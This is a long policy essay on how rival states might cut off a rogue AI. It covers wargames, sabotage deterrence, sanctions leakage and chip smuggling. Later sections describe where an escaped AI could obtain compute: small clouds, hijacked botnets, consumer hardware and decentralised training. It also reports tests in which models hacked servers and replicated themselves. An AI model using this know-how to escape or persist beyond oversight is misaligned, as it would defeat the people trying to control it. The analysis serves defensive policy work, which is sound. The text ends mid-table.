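Suppose a company in country A runs the suspect AI. A joint cut-off would cost A 30 and its rival, B, only 10. If the AI is dangerous, it will do each country a harm of 100, and the chance that it is dangerous is p. A then gains 100p − 30 from the cut-off and B gains 100p − 10, so A always ends up 20 behind. A agrees only if

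100p > 30 + 20k

If A cares only about its own result (k = 0), it agrees to the cut-off once the chance of danger passes 30%. The threshold rises to 50% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 3. B agrees if 100p > 10 − 20k. If k is above 0.5, B wants the cut-off even when it is certain that the AI is harmless, because A would lose more than B. A can work this out, so it has good reason to discount B's warnings, even when they are honest.

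The usual reply is that a system nobody controls threatens both sides. In the formula, a harm that falls equally on both countries cancels out of W − V but remains in V, so a large enough harm outweighs the rivalry. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, A would agree at a 9% chance of danger even with k at 3. The reply is much weaker when the harm falls mainly on one country. The agent in Colgan and colleagues' example, which was extorting money from hospitals and utilities, would leave the rival of the victims' country better off by comparison.

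Compensation can remove the problem. If B pays A 10, the cut-off costs each of them 20, so neither falls behind, and both agree once p passes 20%, whatever the value of k. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains also matter less when there are many states, since a state that falls behind one rival may gain on others. This helps little here, because two countries lead in AI by a wide margin.

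### RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise

RAND ran an exercise that shows how a government might choose between fighting a rival and working with it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same two-hour scenario, which began in spring 2025. Each run had 11 to 14 players, for a total of 50. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the committee of cabinet-level officials that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

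In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

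The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

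The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation on network security. They thought some measures were worth taking whoever was to blame, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating a data centre is a small-scale cut-off, so a coalition could start doing this before it had determined who was to blame.

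In all four runs, the players said they would need other countries, including China, to deal with a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing, opened well before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also wanted plans for rapid diplomacy, because they doubted anyone could arrange cooperation from scratch in time, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency. Many robots used in the United States come from abroad, so shutting them down would require foreign manufacturers' help.

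The exercise is good evidence of what American officials would want, but nobody played the Chinese government, so it is little help in predicting what Beijing would agree to. It also made attribution easier than it would probably be in reality, because the players learned for certain in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. A real government would have to act on a probability and then persuade a rival that it had not made the story up.

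### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, proposed a relationship between rivals that requires much less trust. They reason that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain overwhelming superiority or lose control of a very powerful system, and that because each power knows this, neither should attempt such a project. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

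The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's project and might then secretly tamper with a model's training. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb it. The proposal recommends that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections, to keep the sabotage from leading to a wider war.

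Sabotage requires no supplier's consent, so it appears to avoid the difficulties of joint refusal, but critics doubt that it would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller and two RAND colleagues argued in 2025 that the comparison is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first, based on its judgment of what a rival's computers may soon produce. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued the same year that states would struggle to observe each other's progress well enough. A breakthrough in method might not need a conspicuous new data centre, and a false alarm could start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

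Hendrycks answered the critics later that year in an article with Adam Khoja, defending deterrence as the best available option. Their argument has some merit, because deterrence doesn't require perfect knowledge. A government unsure of its rival's limit has reason to stay well short of it, and tampering with a training run is far less provocative than bombing a building. Sabotage might only delay a project, since a state with several data centres could move the work, but a delay may be all the saboteurs want, particularly if they can cause another.

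The proposal is less useful once a suspect AI is already outside its operators' control. A threat works on people who can choose to stop, but the threatened government may be unable to stop the AI even if it wants to. A rival could still attack the hardware in situation B, where the AI runs at known sites. In situation C, with copies in many unknown places, it would have no definite target. Preparing for sabotage would also make it harder to tell who is responsible when a system misbehaves. If each state keeps hidden access to the other's data centres, each becomes an obvious suspect, and the RAND players treated a Chinese attack as an act of war.

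Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster however fast AI develops, by making its own systems more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The United States could do this without an agreement with China or threats to anyone's data centres, but resilience would only limit the damage done by a rogue AI and would not stop the AI itself.

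### What one state could do alone

A single government would have only drastic measures against copies of an AI that had already spread. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it applies mainly to situation C.

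The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulses could wreck the power grids that people would need to fight the AI, while an AI with shielded machines or backups kept running.

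A second possibility is to shut down the internet, which could be done in several ways, though no state could really do any of them alone. Networks constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. This would be a joint refusal by network companies, with all the difficulties of getting every supplier to take part.

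Vermeer thinks it might be easier to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States. If the servers all went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, when the copies kept by other computers expired. A capable AI could store the numerical addresses and do without names, which exist mainly for human convenience.

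Physically disconnecting the internet is harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Any of these shutdown methods would also leave every copy of the AI intact, and people would have to track them down without the internet.

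The last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AI would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, though still highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI under tight human control may be too constrained to beat an unconstrained opponent, but without that control it could become a second rogue AI. The hunter/killer AI would have one advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

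Vermeer concludes that governments would do better to plan coordinated local and national responses with their partners before a crisis. That seems right for a dispersed AI, and it means that even the most powerful state has to persuade others to cooperate.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to build the back channel that the RAND players wanted. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. The negotiators left chip export controls out of those talks (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Leaving them out keeps an old dispute from blocking the alerts,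 but export controls are one of the main things a cut-off would involve.

On 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments confirmed they would hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

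As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nor had they announced a date for the dialogue's next round, due that month. According to Huxiu's article, the two sides still disagree over who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China insists that neither side set the threshold alone. In the EconoTimes article, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria either side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

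An alert would also not commit any government to act. If Washington reported that an American model had escaped and was running on machines in China, Beijing would know sooner, but it would still have to decide whether to believe the report and whether to switch those machines off. The channel could still make a cut-off more likely. It is embarrassing for a government to report a failure of its own model, so its rival has less reason to suspect a pretext than if the warning were about the rival's model.

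The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Ng expected them to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

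On 23 November, four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. An independent body could help with attribution if both sides trusted its findings more than each other's. The United States seems unlikely to support one soon, given what Trump said in Shenzhen. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety that France and five other countries had joined two weeks earlier. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline, the framework would not exist until late 2027.

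## What leaks through sanctions and embargoes

Governments have often tried to cut countries off from goods they need, but the goods have usually kept arriving, at a higher price. Leakage is supply that reaches a target through third parties, smuggling or unenforced rules. Past sanctions show how it happens and what has sometimes reduced it.

### How an embargo fails

An embargo starts to leak when prices move apart. Once the main suppliers stop selling to a country, its buyers offer more for whatever they can still get. A trader somewhere else can then buy at the ordinary price and resell at the higher one. Suppose the trader pays w for a chip and s for transport and false paperwork, and has a chance r of losing the chip and paying a fine F. Smuggling breaks even when the price in the target country reaches

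P = (w + s + rF) / (1 − r)

In the table, w is $30,000, s is $3,000 and F is $60,000, all invented figures.

| Chance of being caught | Price at which smuggling breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | $33,000 |
| 10% | $43,000 |
| 50% | $126,000 |
| 75% | $312,000 |

Better enforcement makes the goods more expensive, but anyone willing to pay enough can still get them. How much this matters depends on how much the buyer needs. At a 50% chance of capture, 100,000 chips would cost $12.6 billion instead of $3 billion, which might make even a government reconsider. A buyer that needed only 100 chips would pay an extra $9.6 million.

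*Busted Sanctions* (Early 2015) describes how this trade worked for Iran. In 2012 European governments shut Iranian banks out of SWIFT, the network that most banks use for international payments. Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iran kept in Turkish accounts and spent on gold. When this drew attention, the gold went through Dubai instead, and Turkish gold exports to the United Arab Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Most of it travelled in couriers' hand luggage, because each visitor could legally bring in 50 kilograms. August's 36 tons would have taken at least 720 trips.

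The couriers followed Emirati customs rules, so Dubai's authorities had nothing to punish. By then Dubai had been Iran's main trading post for about thirty years, and the trade grew faster after the Emirates became a military ally of the United States in 1994. Early found that close American allies are far more likely than other countries to profit from breaking American sanctions, partly because the alliance protects them from retaliation. A government that wants the sanctions to fail may also supply the target openly, as the Soviet Union did with its aid to Cuba. This is rarer because the government has to pay for the aid, whereas trade is profitable.

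Early's *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) reports that, across nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002, a single country that sharply increased its trade with the target made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year.

Members of a coalition also enforce its rules unevenly. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* (Early and Peterson 2021) reports that few governments invest much in enforcing sanctions. Enforcement can work, though. Early and other colleagues found that American penalties between 2003 and 2015 were associated with significant falls in trade between third countries and the sanctions' targets, even when the penalties fell on someone else. Traders apparently saw others penalized and reconsidered their own risk.

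### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-known count of sanctions successes. They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000 and divided them into 204 observations, because some had several targets or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more out of 16 as a success.

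| Goal of the sanctions | Observations | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

A score of 9 requires only a modest contribution to a goal that was partly achieved. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted five, or 4% of the 115. He attributed 18 of the others to the use or threat of force. In eight he found no evidence that the target had given way, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

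Much of the gap between 34% and 4% comes from asking different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues gave them credit for helping. The higher figure is still relevant, because a coalition facing a dangerous AI would welcome sanctions that only helped. But Pape's figure is the better warning about what happens when nobody can send soldiers.

Newer data have not settled how often sanctions succeed. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 1,547 sanctions cases from 1950 to 2023. Of the 455 meant to defend human rights, about 40% ended in full or partial success and 15% in failure, while 40% were still in force. But the database relies on official statements, and governments that drop sanctions have reason to call them a success.

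All these figures measure whether a government changed its mind, but a cut-off is meant to stop a machine from running. Pape separates sanctions, which are meant to persuade by causing economic pain, from strategic embargoes, which deny an opponent particular goods. A cut-off is closer to an embargo. It could succeed without persuading anyone, or it could cause great expense and still fail because enough chips got through.

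### Whether a larger coalition does better

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that no statistical test had found sanctions to work better when more countries joined, and that several had found the opposite. He used 110 cases from the earlier Hufbauer data, scored cooperation on a four-point scale, and separated coalitions backed by an international organisation from those without such backing. Cooperation helped when an international organisation backed the coalition, but was otherwise associated with significantly smaller concessions from the target.

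Smuggling does not seem to explain the difference. Broad coalitions without an organisation behind them still cost their targets about 3.3% of national income, compared with 1% when one country acted alone. Drezner argues that targets decided to wait because they expected these coalitions to fall apart.

The American grain embargo on the Soviet Union shows how quickly other exporters can fill the gap. Eight days after President Carter announced it in January 1980, the other main exporters promised not to take advantage of it. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then raised their own sales. Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tons that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

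Argentina was one exporter among several, and its defection did more harm through the example it set than through the amount it shipped. In experiments on weakest-link games, people likewise stopped contributing once they expected others to stop. Drezner argues that an international organisation helps mainly by reassuring members that the others are still complying. It can also pay wavering members, and it gives governments an excuse to resist pressure from their own exporters.

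The political scientist Lisa Martin reached a compatible conclusion in *Coercive Cooperation*. According to Diebold's review, the book tested 99 cases since 1945 and found that other states join sanctions when the leading state's commitment is credible. International institutions make the commitment credible, as does the leader's willingness to bear heavy costs. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin explains that the leader persuades other states with threats or payments, which work only if those states believe it will follow through. A leader that has publicly accepted high costs would be embarrassed to back out.

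Bapat and Morgan (2009) disputed this finding. Using a newer set of cases that also covers threats of sanctions, they found that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones. Which type worked better depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an institution took part. The disagreement about which type works better on average is unresolved, but all three studies found that institutions matter. A coalition put together by telephone during an emergency would have no institution behind it, and Drezner found that kind least effective.

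Early and Robert Spice theorised that small bodies such as the European Union secure their members' cooperation better than the United Nations does, according to Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014). But Felbermayr and colleagues cite evidence that even within the EU, the 2014 sanctions on Russia had very different effects from one member to another.

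### Western electronics in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned sales of advanced electronics to it. That August the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary chips that distributors sell by the thousand, so their makers did not know where they ended up.

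Traders in Hong Kong, Turkey, the Emirates and Central Asia soon took over from the old suppliers. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of the goods it most needed for weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the restrictions. China became the main source. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calculated that it supplied about 90% of Russia's imports of these goods in 2023.

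Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of controlled goods China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. In the formula above, a premium like that would imply about a 20% chance of capture. Because part of the rise in Russia's import values came from higher prices, Russia received fewer goods than the dollar totals suggest.

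The clearest reduction came from pressure on a few large banks, which had much to lose and were easier to deter than thousands of small traders. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order that let the US Treasury cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments. By Sher's figures, China's monthly sales of high-priority goods to Russia fell from more than $600 million that December to roughly half that the following spring, though part of the drop may reflect a rush to buy before the order took effect.

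Russia also redirected its oil exports to countries that had not joined the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took close to 75% of Russia's crude exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. Both bought at a discount, so they gained from the sanctions.

### AI chips in China

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but smugglers still get some through. Estimates of how many are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened the rules in April 2025.

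In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Florida company as a front. About 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips got through before agents stopped later shipments. In December prosecutors announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of newer chips, some of them relabelled with an invented company's name.

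The largest case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, one a co-founder. A company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025, and that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. If so, inspection alone is a weak safeguard, which adds to Rehman's worry about buyers who know when inspectors are coming.

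American policy changed several times during this period. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. By August it was allowing them again in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, the day prosecutors announced the Texas case, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, one of the chips in that case, for a 25% share. Such reversals are the opposite of the costly public commitment that Martin recommends. They give allies little reason to bear the cost of enforcement, since the leading state may soon be selling the goods itself.

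### CoCom and the Toshiba sale

The closest precedent for a lasting embargo on technology is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled sales to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 to 1994. It had up to 17 members and was not based on a treaty. Its decisions had to be unanimous, and each member enforced them under its own laws.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied their controllers. CoCom rules banned the sale, so the export papers described simpler machines. An employee of a trading firm involved in the deal told CoCom about it in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial, and the story became public only in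 1987, several years after delivery.

Congress responded by barring Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the US market for three years, and Japan tightened its own controls. Some American politicians estimated that restoring the navy's advantage would cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate is doubtful, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police later reported that companies in several other member countries had made similar sales.

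CoCom outlasted almost any cartel, and its members mostly agreed on who the opponent was. It slowed the Soviet Union's access to technology, though Hufbauer and colleagues cite it as proof that cooperation does not guarantee success. One false form could get around its controls without anyone knowing for years. Members still had time to respond to a late discovery because a machine that makes propellers takes time to have an effect. They might have no time to respond if they discovered late that somebody had been supplying a suspect AI.

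### Fast agreement and lost monitors

Governments can act quickly when the facts are plain. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council imposed an almost total trade embargo on 6 August, with only Cuba and Yemen abstaining. Hufbauer and colleagues treat this case as a rare exception. The invasion was open, so nobody had to argue about what had happened, and it threatened the world's oil supply. The United States also forgave debts to win support, and neighbouring states such as Jordan and Turkey received payments.

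Despite the embargo, Iraq left Kuwait only when an American-led army drove it out in February 1991. The embargo stayed in place to make Iraq give up its banned weapons, but by 1999 the coalition was visibly breaking up. Support for sanctions tends to fade with time. In the Hufbauer data, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. The book advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start, because a gradual build-up gives the target time to find other suppliers.

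One country can also end the monitoring of sanctions. From 2009 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving North Korean weapons, vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen of the 15 members voted to keep it and China abstained. The sanctions remained binding, but the panel closed at the end of April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate. A coalition that relied on the Security Council to check who was still supplying an AI could lose its monitoring in the same way.

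### What carries over to an AI

The 400 chips in the Florida case are negligible for China. But AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so the same shipment would fill 50 servers, which could be plenty for an AI that wanted only to keep some copies running. An embargo that cut smuggling from 140,000 chips a year to 1,400 would be a major success for export control but might make no difference to such an AI. If the AI needed tens of thousands of chips to train a successor, the higher price and the risk of discovery would be serious obstacles.

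Smuggling is also slow. A shipment takes weeks to arrange, and somebody then has to house, power and connect the machines, so smuggling would matter little in an emergency lasting days. Hardware leakage becomes the larger problem in situation C, where copies run in many unknown places and the coalition may have to keep refusing for years.

In other respects an AI is easier to cut off than a country. Iran has ports, customs officers and a central bank, and once goods cross its border no foreign court can take them back. An AI has no territory, so its machines are always in some state whose police could seize them. It also has no legal standing, so it can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name, and a trader who wants its money must deal with a person or company acting for it. The order on Russian payments suggests that banks would be a good place to look for these people and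 companies.

An AI also has no allies by default. Cuba could ask the Soviet Union for help because both governments had something to gain. Sanctions often strengthen a government by uniting its people against foreigners, but no population would rally to a suspect AI, though customers who relied on it might object. The suffering of ordinary Iraqis was one of the main reasons that support for the Iraq embargo faded. A coalition cutting off an AI would not face that problem unless hospitals or utilities had come to depend on the AI.

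These advantages last only while no government protects the AI. If a state took it in, as a prize or a weapon, the AI would gain a territory, a legal owner and an ally, and the coalition would then have to sanction a country.

The AI's operator is a more familiar target, because it can lose money and be persuaded. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where relations had been cordial beforehand and 19% where they had been hostile. Friends have more to lose, and an operator in situation B that buys its chips, cloud services and banking from coalition members also has a lot to lose. Threatening to cut off all of these together may persuade it to switch the system off, unless it has already lost the ability to do so.

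## Computing power outside the coalition's reach

An operator that has lost control of its AI can't switch it off when asked, so the coalition would have to cut off the AI's access to computers. That works only if the AI needs more computing power than it could get from suppliers outside the coalition.

### What one copy needs

A model runs well only if its chips can hold all its weights in memory at once, so the hardware each copy needs depends largely on the model's size. Size is measured in parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 122 billion parameters. It needed two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Models with 27 and 35 billion parameters each needed one older A100 chip, which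 rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

At the same ratio, an H100 holds about 60 billion parameters and costs about $3.25 an hour. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters. The leading American developers don't publish their models' sizes, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them. The table uses the middle of each price range.

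| Model | Parameters | Chips per copy | Rent per hour | Copies that $1 million a month sustains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 1 A100 | $1.50 | 910 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 2 H100s | $6.50 | 210 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 12 H100s | $39 | 35 |
| A frontier model | 5 trillion | 84 H100s | $273 | 5 |

The last two rows are rough because newer chips have more memory and an operator can shrink the weights by storing them less precisely. A copy can also handle dozens of requests at once, so 35 copies of DeepSeek-V3 could run several hundred agents. Crime can bring in sums this large. American prosecutors say LockBit, a ransomware gang, collected at least $500 million in about four years, or roughly $10 million a month.

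Frontier models would be the hardest to run outside the big data centres. Air and colleagues point out that such a model would first have to obtain its own weights and then find much more hardware than a small model needs. It could instead set up a smaller open-weight model to continue its work. The coalition would then face a weaker opponent, but one that might still be capable of extortion.

### Where the machines are

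Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The five largest owners hold about 71% of it, leaving roughly 4.5 million with everyone else. One per cent of those could run more than 3,700 copies of DeepSeek-V3, or more than 500 copies of a frontier model. Most of these chips already have paying users, so the AI would have to outbid them or find owners with machines to spare.

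An AI that had been cut off could most easily look for computing power at small and foreign cloud firms. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted more than 200 companies renting out AI chips in late 2025, about as many as in the largest layer of the earlier example, which closed only 13% of the time. These firms are also spread across many legal systems. For one experiment, Air and colleagues rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three small providers.

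Private owners also rent out machines through online marketplaces, or pool them in networks. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Templar, had about 1/300 of the training capacity of a leading data centre. That is probably over a thousand H100s, enough to run about a hundred copies of DeepSeek-V3. A marketplace can close a customer's account, but the hundreds of people whose machines it lists may never learn what the customer was running.

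Stolen computing time costs the thief almost nothing. Malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers steals computing time, so it gives the best idea of how much criminals can take. In 2019, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil analysed more than a decade of such malware and linked over 4% of all Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine, to illicit mining. The security firm Proofpoint reported in 2018 that one network of hijacked machines, Smominru, had more than 526,000 Windows computers.

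However, most hijacked computers couldn't run a strong model because they lack a chip with enough memory. If we assume for illustration that one in a hundred of Smominru's machines had a suitable graphics card, the network could have run about 5,000 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model, but no copies of a frontier model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an AI spreading this way is probably finding servers that are reachable, poorly protected and equipped with the right chips.

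The last source is hardware that people and organisations own outright, from university clusters to gaming computers. The 27- and 35-billion-parameter models both fall under Epoch AI's 2025 limit of 40 billion parameters for what a top consumer graphics card can run. Only the electricity and internet companies could cut off such a machine remotely, and a gaming computer uses no more power than a small heater.

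### Running a model on scattered machines

An AI with a thousand machines in a thousand places can't use them as one data centre. *Agora* (2026) explains that chips inside one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, while chips in different servers exchange tens of gigabytes. Epoch AI puts the upload speed of a typical home connection at 60 megabits a second, which is more than a thousand times slower than the links between servers.

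If a model is too big for one machine, several machines can each hold part of it, but every token (a word or fragment of a word) has to pass through all of them in turn. With ten machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, the model produces two tokens a second. Petals, a volunteer project, generated up to six a second with a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023. A data centre can serve many users at once, each at several times that speed.

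Even very cheap hardware can work this way. Nolan describes how Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, so a complete copy ran, slowly, on about $825 of equipment. If each of Smominru's machines had contributed as much memory as one TV box did, the network could have held about 35,000 such copies. A small model that fits on a single machine avoids the delay, so scattered hardware suits many small models much better than one big one.

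### Training on scattered machines

Training is harder to spread across many sites, because the machines have to keep combining what they have learned. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary methods over home internet connections would take 5,000 years. Researchers have greatly reduced the traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing its results, and by compressing the data the sites send.

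Spreading training across more sites lowers the model's quality. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase has the same proportional effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

Several groups have trained models this way. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that volunteers with consumer hardware finished in 22 days, which would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months. The largest run so far, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, on machines from anyone who wanted to join. The model performed about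 as well as centrally trained models of similar size, including Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, though those models were by then far behind the best.

In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest scattered training runs had used a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models. Compute for scattered training was growing about 20-fold a year, and compute for frontier training fivefold. If both rates held, the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the networks could gather enough machines to close it this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power to do as much computation in about 100 days as was used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model.

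These results support the idea that a coalition could stop an AI from training a stronger successor even if it could not stop the AI from running. Improving an existing model would be harder to prevent, since much of the work is generating and scoring practice answers, which machines can do separately. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model in this way.

### Whether an AI could get onto these machines

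An AI would also have to obtain compute and install itself on it without human help. In its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale once they had these skills. This was mostly a forecast, because models at the time lacked several of those skills.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built the RepliBench tests for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The 86 tasks separately measure the skills of obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, setting the model up on new machines and keeping it there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat, though all were improving quickly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

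Later that year, AISI reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that newer models were best at obtaining compute and money and weakest at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models losing track of what they were doing.

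Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter open-weight model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
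|---|---|---|
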